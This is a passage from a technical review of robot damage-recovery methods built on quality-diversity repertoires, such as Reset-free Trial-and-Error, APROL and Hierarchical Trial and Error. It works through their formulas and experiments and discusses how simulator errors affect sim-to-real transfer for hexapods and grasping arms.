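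IT&E also requires the robot to find a working gait before it returns to its task. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and Mouret (2016), in *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery*, contrast this with a wounded animal, which relearns how to walk on the way back to its nest. To let a robot do the same, they had the Gaussian processes predict each gait's corrected displacement (how far and in which direction it moves the robot) instead of its corrected speed, which is useful only for walking fast in one direction. The robot can use these displacements to reach any target.

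They tried this on a simulated point that takes steps of length 0.1, with damage that turned half of its possible directions by about 29 degrees. Over 50 runs, it reached a target in almost as few steps as it would have needed with perfect knowledge of the damage. IT&E needed many more, because it first had to learn to move in four directions. A simulated hexapod with a missing leg gave a similar result. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret then added a planner that takes obstacles and uncertainty into account, and called the full method Reset-free Trial-and-Error (RTE).

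### A repertoire of displacements

RTE starts with MAP-Elites and a simulation of the intact robot. The hexapod's controller has 36 parameters, and each gait runs for three seconds. The behavior descriptor **a** is the simulated endpoint (x, y), rescaled so that both coordinates lie between 0 and 1:

**a** = ((x − x_min)/(x_max − x_min), (y − y_min)/(y_max − y_min))

For the hexapod, x and y range from −2 to 2 meters. When two gaits fall in the same cell, MAP-Elites compares their heading errors:

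p = |θ − θ_d|

Here θ is the robot's final heading and θ_d is the heading at the end of a circular arc to the same endpoint, as in TBR-Evolution. A smaller error is better, but the published pseudocode keeps the gait with the larger value of p, so an implementation has to negate the error.

Two runs of MAP-Elites, with 100,000 simulations each, produced two repertoires of about 1,500 gaits. As with IT&E's map, neither run used transfer tests to screen out simulator exploits.

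### Correcting the displacements

Four Gaussian processes correct the simulated displacements. They predict the forward displacement, the sideways displacement, and the cosine and sine of the change in heading. Using the cosine and sine avoids the jump from 359 degrees to 0. For each output, RTE uses IT&E's formulas for the corrected prediction and its variance, with displacements in place of speeds. It uses a different function for the similarity of two gaits with descriptors **a** and **a**′:

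k(**a**, **a**′) = 0.5 · exp(−‖**a** − **a**′‖² / l²)

For the hexapod, the length scale l is 0.03, which corresponds to 12 cm on the floor. One trial therefore changes the predictions only for gaits with nearby simulated endpoints.

Suppose a damaged hexapod has to reach a target 100 cm straight ahead, and getting within 20 cm counts as success. It tries gait A, which should take it 60 cm ahead. Instead, it moves 30 cm ahead and 20 cm to the right, still facing forward. The target is now 70 cm ahead of the robot and 20 cm to its left. Two other gaits could get it there:

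| Gait | Simulated displacement | Corrected displacement | Predicted distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 66 cm ahead, 8 cm left | 51 cm ahead, 2 cm right | 13 cm before correction, 29 cm after |
| C | 60 cm ahead, 32 cm left | 60 cm ahead, 32 cm left | 16 cm before and after |

B's simulated endpoint is 10 cm from A's, or 0.025 in descriptor units. Ignoring the small noise term, B receives exp(−(0.025/0.03)²) ≈ 0.50 of A's error, so its predicted endpoint moves 15 cm back and 10 cm to the right. C's simulated endpoint is 32 cm from A's, too far for the trial to affect C's prediction. B looked slightly better than C for this step before the trial, but after the correction only C is predicted to reach the target, so the robot tries C.

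The robot plans its next step from where A left it and never goes back to repeat A. The trial has still moved it about 27 cm closer to the target.

As in IT&E, a trial can wrongly change the prediction for a neighboring gait that works differently. The risk is greater with RTE because its descriptor does not include how the robot reached its endpoint. The short length scale limits the harm, but the robot then needs more trials to correct the whole repertoire.

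### Planning with uncertain displacements

A target several meters away requires a sequence of gaits, and the errors add up. RTE chooses the sequence with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many sequences, simulates where each would take the robot, and concentrates on the first gaits that have given the best results so far.

To simulate one step, the program draws the robot's next state at random from a normal distribution:

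s_next ~ N(s + μ(**a**), Σ(**a**))

Here s is the robot's current position and heading, and Σ(**a**) contains the variances from the Gaussian processes. Each time the search samples the same gait, the simulated robot ends in a different place, and these places are more spread out if the gait's displacement is uncertain. The spread may matter little in open space, but next to an obstacle some of the samples end in a collision and lower the gait's average score.

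Reaching the target adds 100 points and a collision subtracts 1,000. Each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.9, so shorter routes score higher. Suppose a shortcut reaches the target in three steps but might cause a collision on the first, while a safe detour takes six steps. The shortcut scores 81 points if it succeeds, and the detour scores 59. With collision probability q, the shortcut's expected score is 81(1 − q) − 1,000q. This is less than 59 once q exceeds about 2 percent, so the planner takes the detour at any higher risk.

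Unlike IT&E, RTE gives no bonus for trying uncertain gaits on the robot. Its search explores rarely sampled steps during planning, but this takes only computing time. The robot then executes the step with the highest average score, so it learns mostly about the gaits its current task requires.

How cautious the planner is depends on the size of the variances. Before any trial, the published settings give each output a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of 0.71. If the hexapod's displacements are in meters, that standard deviation is more than the 60 cm gait A was supposed to cover. For the simulated wheeled robot, whose displacements can reach 100 units, it is negligible. Anyone adapting the method to another robot should therefore set the variance to match typical errors on that robot.

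Searching thousands of gaits is slow, so the program first finds a rough route on a grid. It then draws 100 gaits at random from the repertoire and keeps the one that best matches the route's direction. Even so, choosing one step took up to about 50 seconds. After each step, the program updates the Gaussian processes and plans again.

### How much ability the simulated robots recovered

The researchers compared RTE with planning alone, which used the same repertoire and replanned after every step but never corrected the predictions. They also tested GP-TEXPLORE, their modified version of an earlier learning algorithm. GP-TEXPLORE had no repertoire and learned the effects of the controller's parameters from scratch.

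The first robot was a simulated two-wheeled vehicle with its right wheel turning at half speed. It had to reach 30 targets in an arena with an obstacle in the middle in each of 50 runs. The vehicle needed a median of 22.3 steps per target with RTE, 26.0 with GP-TEXPLORE and 32.1 with planning alone. An intact vehicle needed 14.1. Dividing the intact vehicle's figure by each of the others gives the share of ability recovered, which was 63 percent for RTE, 54 percent for GP-TEXPLORE and 44 percent for planning alone.

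The simulated hexapod had to reach 30 targets, each 3.5 meters from the last. The researchers tested three kinds of damage on flat and rough ground, again with 50 runs for each combination. The table gives the percentage of ability recovered with the first and second repertoire:

| Damage | RTE, flat | Planning alone, flat | RTE, rough | Planning alone, rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle leg shortened | 78, 78 | 67, 64 | 74, 80 | 65, 68 |
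| Back leg shortened | 75, 61 | 63, 50 | 74, 59 | 68, 51 |
| Back leg shortened, middle leg missing | 58, 61 | 44, 38 | 52, 61 | 44, 40 |

RTE did better than planning alone in all 12 comparisons. The researchers write that it almost always recovered more than 60 percent of the robot's ability, but the figures show this in only 9 of the 12. GP-TEXPLORE never reached a target in the roughly 600 steps available, so the repertoire was essential on the more complicated robot. Planning alone still recovered 38 to 68 percent, since replanning from the measured position makes up for many errors without learning.

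The same simulator produced and tested the repertoire, as in IT&E's simulated comparison, so the flat-ground results provide almost no evidence about simulator exploits. The rough ground adds a mismatch, but only between two simulated floors.

### The physical hexapod

The researchers then removed the middle right leg from a real hexapod and ran it in two arenas, one with an obstacle in the middle. It had to reach ten targets in one arena and five in the other, each about 2.8 meters from the last. They ran each method five times in each arena. These were the median numbers of three-second steps per target, with the 25th and 75th percentiles in parentheses:

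| Arena | RTE | Planning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ten targets | 13 (12–14) | 28 (24–31) |
| Five targets | 18 (14–19) | 25 (24–43) |

Learning reduced the number of steps by more than half in the first arena and by a little over a quarter in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. Without learning, the robot tended to get stuck against the obstacle.

Thirteen steps take only 39 seconds of walking, but planning takes up to 50 seconds per step, so reaching one target could take more than ten minutes. That would probably be acceptable for a robot trying to leave a collapsed building, but it would be too slow for one that has to react to moving objects.

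The correction helped more in the first physical arena than in any simulated hexapod test, where planning alone needed at most about 1.6 times as many steps as RTE. The researchers attribute this to the reality gap, since the correction on the real robot has to make up for simulator errors as well as damage. This is plausible, but the simulated tests did not include the same damage. Testing RTE on an undamaged real hexapod, as was done with IT&E, would have shown more directly how well it corrects simulator errors.

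The paper also lists as a contribution a physical hexapod that recovers most of its locomotion abilities, but it gives recovery percentages only for simulation. The distance between targets allows a rough estimate for the physical robot. With RTE, the real robot advanced about 22 cm per step in the first arena, while an intact simulated robot with the same repertoire advanced about 45 cm per step. This suggests that the real robot recovered about half of its locomotion abilities, but its targets were closer together, so it may have spent more of its steps turning.

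RTE did less well in a later physical test. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) sent a hexapod without its middle right leg through a maze. They built four repertoires for each method and ran each one four times. With RTE, the robot needed a median of 53 steps and had trouble turning left. RTE's median had been 28 steps in simulated mazes with other kinds of leg damage.

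RTE's repertoire stores only one gait for each endpoint, so it has no alternative if that gait relies on the missing leg. Allard and colleagues therefore stored short movements that take the robot to the same place using different legs, and combined these into longer ones. RTE's planner still decided where to go, and another Gaussian process helped choose which legs to use. The robot got through the maze in a median of 26 steps, compared with 32 when the legs were chosen at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from having alternatives rather than from learning which one was best. With one of RTE's four repertoires, the robot needed only 28 steps, so RTE's results depended heavily on which gaits the simulation supplied.

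### Which exploits become usable

RTE can use some simulator exploits that a transferability score would reject. Suppose a gait leaps 80 cm forward in simulation because its feet rebound too hard, but always moves the real robot 15 cm to the left. The transferability approach would avoid this gait because its disparity is large. After one trial, RTE predicts a displacement close to 15 cm to the left, so the planner can use the gait as a sidestep. The repertoire still lists the gait under its simulated endpoint, but the planner uses the corrected displacement.

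An erratic exploit remains a problem. If the gait moves the robot 50 cm forward on one trial and 10 cm backward on the next, the Gaussian process predicts a value near the average of 20 cm forward, which neither trial produced. The predicted variance depends on which gaits the robot has tried but not on the results, so it falls just as quickly for an erratic gait as for a consistent one. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.001 in the earlier algorithm. With this value and RTE's other settings, a single trial would reduce the hexapod's predicted standard deviation from 71 cm to about 3 cm. The planner would then treat the erratic gait as reliable, even when the robot is beside a wall.

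Repeated trials could show how much a gait's real displacements vary, and a model with a separate noise level for each gait could give the planner this information, but RTE has neither. It updates its predictions whenever the robot uses a gait, so the planner will eventually be less likely to choose a gait that does badly several times. However, those failures happen during the task.

Exploits may be erratic more often than ordinary gaits. Mouret and colleagues say that dynamic gaits are hard to simulate because they are unstable. That instability would also make them sensitive to small differences in the real floor or the robot's starting posture. A gait that succeeds in simulation because of a precisely timed bounce would therefore be badly simulated and hard to repeat. None of the RTE experiments measured how many mispredicted gaits were consistent, so it is unclear how often an exploit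 becomes useful.

### What the robot has to know

In the RTE experiments, the program had a complete map of the arena, and external motion-capture cameras tracked the robot. In an unfamiliar building, a robot would have to map its surroundings and estimate its position using its own sensors. Errors in the position estimate would enter the displacement measurements, and the Gaussian processes would treat them as errors in the gait. The researchers suggest mapping the surroundings during the task as a next step, but they expect a planner that fully accounts for uncertainty about the map to take longer to run.

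RTE also assumes that a gait has the same effect wherever the robot starts it. This assumption is reasonable if the robot can stop between steps and the ground doesn't change much. But without resets, a robot may begin a gait with its legs in an awkward position or while leaning against something. The measured displacement then depends partly on the previous gait, and a consistent gait can look erratic. The simulated hexapod coped with rough ground, where the assumption does not strictly hold, though one repertoire recovered only 52 percent of the robot's ability after the worst damage.

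The method also slows down as it collects data, because the Gaussian processes' computation time grows with the cube of the number of trials. The researchers put the practical limit at a few hundred steps. Discarding old trials would reduce the slowdown and also let the robot drop measurements made before its latest damage.

When a robot learns during a task, its bad trials also count against its performance. Kim measured this effect on a simulated hexapod by comparing adaptation with keeping the old gait. To limit the loss, the method runs the best gait found so far between trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final gait was 0.086 better than the old one, but a score averaged over the recovery and the final gait rose by only 0.009, which could be chance. When the damage locked a leg's joints, the old gait still worked fairly well, and adapting lowered the average score slightly, though this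 could also be chance. Adaptation is more likely to be worthwhile on a long mission. In one of the RTE simulations with severe damage, after the first two to four targets, the robot walked for about 30 seconds to reach each target, compared with 50 to 60 seconds with planning alone.

### Learning the repertoire itself without resets

RTE avoids resets only after the repertoire is complete. While building it, MAP-Elites still returns the simulated robot to its starting position before every simulation. *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022) removes resets from this stage too. Its algorithm, Reset-Free Quality-Diversity (RF-QD), trains several neural networks to predict how the robot will move. It uses these predictions to evolve new gaits, then selects one that should be informative and keep the robot in a safe area. If the robot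 leaves that area, the algorithm switches to the previously tested gait that should bring it closest to safety.

To judge safety, the algorithm calculates

ε(s) = (distance from s to the nearest danger − β) / (largest such distance so far − β)

where β is a safety margin. A gait is acceptable only if ε stays positive at its predicted endpoint. In a stricter version, the cosine of the angle between the robot's movement and the safest direction must be at least ε(1 − ε). Lim and colleagues describe this rule as strictest near the border, but the printed formula is strictest halfway, where it allows a deviation of about 76 degrees. At the border it allows 90 degrees.

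They tested the stricter version on a simulated hexapod in a safe circle with a radius of two meters, using ten runs of 10,000 trials each. RF-QD needed no resets and left the circle about once per run. The same algorithm without safe gait selection averaged 114 resets per run, and an ordinary repertoire algorithm averaged 54. The paper includes a picture of a real robot moving safely around obstacles, but leaves learning on a physical robot to future work.

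*Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* reported that test a year later. A small quadruped with 12 motorized joints learned for two hours inside a circle with a radius of half a meter. A ring around the circle, a quarter of a meter wide, served as a recovery zone, and the run ended if the robot left it. The researchers ran each version of the algorithm four times. Full RF-QD averaged about 600 trials per run, while the versions without a recovery behavior left the zone after about 100.

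Removing the neural networks instead gave the robot more time to walk, and it completed about 1,400 trials. This version did slightly better than full RF-QD in a maze test that used RTE to plan the route. Being able to return to safety therefore mattered more than the predictions, although the predictions let the robot learn a similarly good repertoire from fewer than half as many trials, with less wear.

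Even when learning on the robot replaces the physics simulator, evolution can exploit errors in the neural networks' predictions. But a gait enters the final repertoire only after the robot has tried it, and the repertoire records its measured displacement. When the robot later uses a stored gait to return to safety, the program moves the gait's recorded endpoint 80 percent of the way toward the new measurement. This keeps the record current as the robot wears, though an erratic gait's recorded endpoint will change a lot with each use.

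The robot still depended on motion capture, a known training area, and cables for power and data. In the newer experiment by Grillotti and colleagues, a larger quadruped learned for five hours. That experiment also needed some resets, because a person had to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area.

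## What happens when the simulated repertoire is a poor starting point?

IT&E and RTE each start from a single repertoire, evolved for an intact robot on a flat floor. If the real situation differs greatly from the simulated one, the robot tests controllers that cannot work in its first trials, and each failure corrects the predictions only for similar controllers.

Suppose a slippery floor halves the displacement of every gait in an RTE repertoire that covers a circle with a radius of 60 cm. With RTE's length scale, the program applies at least half of the error measured in a trial only to gaits whose simulated endpoints lie within 10 cm of the tested gait's endpoint. The repertoire's circle has 36 times the area of a circle with a 10 cm radius, so correcting every gait by at least half would take at least 36 trials. A length scale of 30 cm would reduce this to about six, but the program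 would also apply one bad gait's error to many neighbors that work well.

In *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021) evolved maps for IT&E with a fairly high friction coefficient of 0.7 to discourage gaits that drag the feet. The real floor was polyester carpet, and the robot's feet slipped on it. This poor starting point slowed the search, which needed 9 to 12 trials in two runs with an undamaged robot, compared with 2 to 5 for Cully and colleagues' hexapod. The robot still ended up walking faster than with its standard tripod gait, and about twice as fast as that gait when one or two legs had failed.

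### Choosing among several maps

A robot can carry maps for many situations and use its trials to choose among them, instead of correcting one map. *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2017) added this choice to a search like IT&E's. Each map serves as the simulated prior of its own Gaussian process. After every trial, the program calculates each map's likelihood, which measures how well its predictions match the results so far.

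Always using the likeliest map would be a mistake. Early trials usually go badly, so the best match is often a map in which nothing works, and such a map gives the robot no reason to try one gait over another. Pautrat and colleagues therefore choose the combination of map and gait with the highest value of

EI(x) · p(results so far | map)

where EI is the expected improvement. Suppose a pessimistic map fits the failures five times as well as a hopeful one, but offers an expected improvement of only 2 cm, against 50 cm for the hopeful map. The products are 5 × 2 = 10 and 1 × 50 = 50, so the robot follows the hopeful map.

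On a simulated arm with five joints, the method had ten priors, none of them for the actual target. It came within 15 cm of the target after seven or eight trials, while a search without a prior and one that picked priors at random both needed more than 20. A simulated hexapod had five trials to learn to climb stairs. The method beat both random choice of priors and a search that used one map made for those stairs. The researchers explain that the method had five maps for those stairs and could use the best of them. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having more maps, whether or not the method identifies the situation. When two legs were shortened on flat ground, a kind of damage that none of the maps covered, the method did no better than a search using a single map of the intact robot.

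The physical hexapod had 105 maps, 15 for the intact robot and 15 for the loss of each leg. Pautrat and colleagues ran five replicates of ten trials with a missing rear leg, which the maps covered, and another five with a shortened rear leg, which they did not. In both cases the robot found better gaits than with a single map of the intact robot. The physical tests did not include random choice among the same 105 maps, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing maps well and how much came from having more gaits available.

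### How APROL selects a gait

This search needs a reset after every trial, like IT&E. Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019), in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics*, applied the same idea to a robot that learns during its task without resets. Their algorithm, Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-Based Online Learning (APROL), works as follows:

1. Before deployment, MAP-Elites evolves a separate repertoire for each of several simulated situations, such as a damaged leg, a slippery floor or a new object to push.
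2. Each repertoire supplies the simulated prior for its own Gaussian processes, which predict displacements as in RTE.
3. During the task, a path planner divides the route to the goal into short sub-goals.
4. The program scores each repertoire by how closely its gaits have matched their simulated displacements on the real robot.
5. It selects one gait from all the repertoires, based on the repertoire's score and the gait's chance of reaching the next sub-goal.
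6. The robot executes the gait. The program then updates the model for the repertoire that supplied it and plans again from the robot's new position.

The selected gait π, from repertoire Π, is the one with the highest value of

P(g | π, D, Π) · P(π) · P(Π | D)

Here g is the sub-goal and D is the set of displacements measured so far. The first factor is the probability density that the Gaussian processes assign to ending at the sub-goal. Setting P(π) to zero for gaits whose simulated displacement is far from the required one can save computing time, but a narrow filter can exclude useful gaits, such as one that leaps forward in simulation but works as a sidestep on the real robot.

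The last factor measures how well the repertoire fits. A trial in which the real displacement differs from the simulated one by a distance d scores ψ = exp(−k·d²), so a perfect match scores 1. The repertoire's total is

U(Π) = (average ψ) + m · √(ln n / N)

where n is the number of trials so far and N is the number that used this repertoire. The added term favors repertoires that the robot has rarely tried, and m sets its strength. Dividing U(Π) by the sum over all repertoires gives P(Π | D).

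Suppose a hexapod with a blocked leg has two repertoires, one for an intact robot and one for a blocked leg, and has tried one gait from each. Let k be 20 per square meter and m be 0.1. After two trials, the added term is 0.1 × √(ln 2) ≈ 0.08 for both:

| Repertoire | Error in its trial | ψ | U | P(Π given D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 25 cm | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Blocked leg | 5 cm | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.74 |

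For the next step, suppose the model predicts that the best intact gait will end exactly on the sub-goal and the best blocked-leg gait will end 5 cm away. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the relative chances of reaching the sub-goal are 1 and exp(−5²/(2 × 10²)) ≈ 0.88. Multiplying these by the repertoire scores gives 0.26 for the intact gait and 0.65 for the blocked-leg gait, so the robot uses the blocked-leg gait.

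This choice is sensitive to the settings. In the published hexapod experiment, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.03, or 3 cm if displacements are in meters. With a standard deviation of 3 cm, the products become 0.26 and 0.18, and the robot picks the intact gait even though that repertoire's last prediction was off by 25 cm. A larger m also weakens the selection. With m at its theoretical value of √2, the two repertoires would score 0.41 and 0.59.

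The formula for U is also undefined for a repertoire the robot has never tried, because N is then zero. Programs that use this kind of score usually start by trying every option once, but APROL's hexapod had 57 repertoires and reached its goals within 30 steps, too few to try each one. Anyone implementing the method therefore needs a different starting rule.

### How well did APROL work?

Kaushik and colleagues ran 40 simulated replicates of each task. They removed the repertoire that exactly matched the test from APROL's set, so the priors did not cover the situation in any simulated test. As a near-ideal comparison, they gave the algorithm a single repertoire made for a very similar situation. The other comparisons used a single random repertoire or switched off the Gaussian process correction.

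In one task, a robotic arm pushed objects of unknown shape to a target, using repertoires for seven objects. For both a triangular object and a bar, APROL did about as well with these repertoires as with only the one that nearly matched the object, and better than with a random one. The researchers report that correcting the repertoires helped with the bar. They do not report this for the triangle, where choosing a suitable repertoire may have been enough.

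In the other task, a hexapod with damaged legs had to reach a goal on a floor with reduced friction. The 57 repertoires were a random selection from 108 combinations of leg damage and friction coefficient (0.6, 1.0 or 5.0). APROL again beat RTE and did about as well as it did with a near-matching repertoire. However, RTE had to use one randomly chosen repertoire, which might have been made for damage to other legs. RTE was originally used with a repertoire for the intact robot, which could have been a better starting point.

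A physical hexapod with a blocked leg then had to walk around a wooden box. Using APROL, it reached the goal in all eight runs and recovered up to 88 percent of the intact robot's ability, judged by the time it took. Eight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 30 percent. Kaushik and colleagues report no physical runs with RTE or a single repertoire, so the result doesn't show whether choosing among repertoires helped the robot recover.

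Allard and colleagues later wrote their own version of APROL and compared it with RTE in a maze. In simulation, with seven kinds of leg damage, APROL was the slowest method, taking a median of 39 steps against 28 for RTE. APROL had 21 repertoires, each for damage to one or two legs. A six-legged robot has exactly 21 such combinations, so the right repertoire was presumably in the set, and the robot may have lost time trying the others. Allard and colleagues instead suggest that APROL had too few repertoires, and note that they also used a different planner.

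The ranking changed on the physical hexapod. APROL needed about as many steps as a version of RTE with a much larger repertoire, which had a median of 46, while ordinary RTE had a median of 53. Several priors may help more when the simulator's errors add to the damage, but the evidence is limited to one maze and one missing leg.

If the damage is known, a robot could skip the search for the right repertoire. Kim gave one model the type of damage and the affected leg as inputs, so it covered situations that APROL would divide among separate repertoires. Kim trained the model on simulated damage to three of the six legs and tested it on damage to the other three and on friction slightly outside the training range. The final gaits were still poor after an amputation or fracture. Unlike APROL, this method also needs a correct diagnosis.

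### Storing several ways to make each movement

Allard and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Trial and Error (HTE), builds its alternatives in three layers, all for the intact robot. The lowest layer contains one-second movements of a single leg. The middle layer combines six of these into one second of walking, and the top layer chains three of those walking segments into a three-second movement.

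The middle layer holds different versions of the same walking movement, sorted by which legs touch the ground more than 30 percent of the time. Six legs give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, though some are impossible, such as walking on no legs. The planner searches only the top layer, and the legs are chosen afterwards, based on the errors measured so far.

One could also store all the alternatives in a single flat repertoire. Allard and colleagues tried this and got about 72,500 gaits, compared with about 3,000 movements in HTE's top layer. Planning with the flat repertoire was so slow that the physical robot took more than four times as long to get through the maze as it did with HTE.

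In simulation, HTE needed a median of 24 steps, four fewer than RTE. It also had 78 percent fewer failed runs, meaning runs the robot had not finished after 80 steps, often because it had flipped over or was stuck in a corner. When the researchers told the program which leg was damaged, the median fell to 19 steps, so the automatic choice of legs was far from perfect. The advantage over RTE was larger on the physical hexapod.

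The robot has the fewest alternatives near the edge of the reachable area, where it would need them most. Few combinations of legs produced the intended movement there, and the errors were larger. The lower layers also limit the upper ones, because HTE can't build a gait from leg movements missing from its bottom repertoire.

### Does the type of controller matter?

The controller's design also limits which gaits a repertoire can contain. *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot*, a 2025 University of Cape Town study by Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues, compared five kinds of hexapod controller, each with maps of 5,000 to 40,000 cells. The researchers used no physical robot. They generated the maps in the PyBullet simulator, then tested recovery in the same simulator with one or two legs locked in a retracted position.

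The table gives the best score for each controller's maps over all the damage tests. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when more cells contain gaits and when those gaits are faster.

| Controller | Best score | Map size |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, evolved connection by connection | 0.90 | 10,000 |
| Neural network, generated from a geometric pattern | 0.75 | 5,000 |
| Rhythm generators that restart when a foot lands | 0.72 | 10,000 |
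| Planned foot trajectories | 0.61 | 10,000 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.19 | 40,000 |

The network evolved connection by connection also gave the fastest gaits after damage, averaging 68 percent of the maximum speed. The researchers attribute this to its ability to move each leg differently, which suits a robot whose working legs are no longer symmetrical. Controllers based on rhythms or geometric patterns tend to produce regular, symmetrical gaits.

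The ranking could change on a real robot. A network that can produce irregular movements may also exploit the simulator in more ways, and because the damage tests used the same physics, any exploit would have raised its score in those tests too. The rhythm generators restart whenever a simulated foot touches the ground, so an error in contact timing changes the rest of the gait. Mailer and colleagues' physical robot used planned foot trajectories, a more restrictive design, and its feet still slipped.

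### When every repertoire has the same error

APROL's 57 repertoires differed in leg damage and friction, but Kaushik and colleagues simulated them all in the PyBullet simulator. They report that on the physical hexapod, even the repertoire made for the exact damage gave a very high mismatch. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing a simulator's parameters has limited value because the method for computing contacts, the numerical integration and the motor model stay the same. An exploit that depends on one of these can therefore appear in every repertoire.

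In the standard law for dry friction, for example, a foot can push equally hard in every direction along the floor before it slips, so its limit forms a circle. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, lists Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART among the engines that replace this circle with a polygon, which biases friction toward the corners. Pautrat and colleagues and Allard and colleagues used DART. If the polygon has four equal sides, a foot can push up to 41 percent harder toward a corner than toward the middle of a side. Raising the friction coefficient makes the polygon larger but doesn't change its shape, so the same directions have an advantage in all the repertoires. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, compared the contact methods behind common simulators and found that some of the usual approximations can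 severely widen the reality gap.

If all the repertoires predict that a gait will move the robot 60 cm, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that it will. APROL's selection score doesn't reveal the problem either, because the program divides by the total, so the score only compares the repertoires with each other. Suppose an error in the engine makes both repertoires in the earlier example miss by 25 cm. Each would get a score of 0.5, just as if both had missed by 5 cm. The average ψ before the division would show the poor fit, since it would be 0.29 instead of 0.95. A program could stop relying on the whole set when even the best repertoire has a low average ψ, but measuring this would require trials on the real robot.

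Repertoires built in different engines would have less similar errors. Lei and colleagues trained humanoid controllers in three simulators at once and tested them in a fourth, MuJoCo. The success rate was 52.8 percent higher than with training in one simulator, and the controllers also worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that some mixture of the simulators is closer to reality than any one of them. This is plausible if their errors are in different directions. For example, if a real foot rebounds at 10 percent of its landing speed and two simulators predict 5 and 15 percent, their average is correct. But if they predict 0 and 2 percent, no mixture of them can predict more than 2 percent.

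Different engines can err in the same direction. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) threw an acrylic cube onto a wooden table and used 550 recorded tosses to tune the contact settings of Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, which each compute contact differently. After tuning, all three reproduced impacts without a bounce surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce elastic rebounds. The tuned friction coefficients were 0.10, 0.22 and 0.36, although a tilt test on the real cube had given 0.18, so the best-fitting settings were partly compensating for other errors. A gait that depends on how a foot bounces could therefore look much the same in all three engines and still fail on the robot.

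Learning the repertoire on the real robot avoids simulator errors, but variety alone does not make the repertoire a good starting point after damage. When a whole leg failed, the robot recovered less well with the varied skills learned by Grillotti and colleagues' method than with those from a competing method, which kept all its skills close to the best one.

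## Can tests in simulation alone find the controllers that will fail?

The screening methods described so far all need trials on the physical robot, which is impractical for the largest repertoires. *Towards Robust Prehensile Manipulation in Open-Ended Environments* (Kappel, Khoramshahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 62 million simulated grasps on 5,000 objects. Trying each grasp once on a real robot, at one per minute, would take about 118 years. Tests in simulation, such as rerunning each controller with different friction or in a different physics engine, can cover far more controllers. But such a test can expose an exploit only if it changes the feature of the simulation that the exploit depends on.

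Grasping provides the best evidence, because researchers have tried thousands of stored grasps on real robots. Each controller in a grasp repertoire moves the arm to an object and closes the gripper, and the behavior descriptor is the gripper's position when it grasps the object. These repertoires are hard to evolve because most random arm movements pick nothing up, which gives the search nothing to improve. Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, compared 15 algorithms on ten simulated grasping tasks. The most efficient was a variant of MAP-Elites that prioritizes mutating grasps that already work.

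### Replaying each grasp a hundred times

Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, took grasps that had succeeded in the PyBullet simulator and replayed each one 100 times with small random changes. Varying a simulation in this way is called domain randomization. A grasp's robustness score was the share of replays in which it still worked. The researchers calculated four such scores:

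| Score | What changed between replays | Amount of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Where the object started | Standard deviation of 5 mm, the typical error of their vision system |
| Joints | Positions of the arm's joints | Standard deviation of 0.002, similar to the noise on real joints |
| Friction | Resistance to rolling and spinning | Rolling coefficient from 0.01 to 0.04, spinning coefficient from 0.1 to 0.4 |
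| Mixture | All of these together | As above |

They scored success or failure instead of the difference between simulated and real movements, because an arm can stray far from its simulated path and still pick up the object.

The team then ran 7,183 grasps on three robots, using 32 household objects such as a mug, a padlock and a power drill. They placed each object where it had been in simulation and replayed the arm's movements without feedback. A grasp succeeded if the object stayed in the gripper after a disturbance. Every grasp had worked in the original simulation, but only 34 percent worked on the robots:

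| Robot | Gripper | Grasps tried | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter | Two fingers | 6,815 | 33% |
| UR5 with a Schunk hand | Five fingers | 191 | 38% |
| Franka Research 3 | Two fingers | 177 | 44% |

The Baxter also had more of the difficult objects, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the robots. The algorithm used to evolve the grasps made some difference too. Grasps from the MAP-Elites variant, which selected for stability, worked 41 percent of the time, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two algorithms based only on whether a grasp succeeded.

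The robustness scores predicted real success only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.27. Even an ideal score could not reach a correlation of 1, because a grasp with a 70 percent chance of success either works or fails on any one trial. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each equaled the true chance of success, the correlation would be about 0.58.

On the Franka Research 3, the mixture score was better at picking out good grasps than at rejecting bad ones:

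| Grasps tried | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five lowest scores | 38% |
| Random choice | 44% |
| Five highest scores | 60% |
| Five highest scores after further evolution | 84% |

The lowest-scoring grasps did almost as well as randomly chosen ones, so discarding every low-scoring grasp would throw away many that work. All these differences are uncertain because the first three rows come from only 177 grasps.

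For the last row, Huber and colleagues ran MAP-Elites again, starting from the existing repertoire and using the mixture score as the fitness, to produce new grasps instead of only choosing among the old ones. The best grasps scored close to 100 percent, yet 16 percent of the attempts on the robot still failed. When all the leading candidates score that high, the score can't be used to tell which ones will fail.

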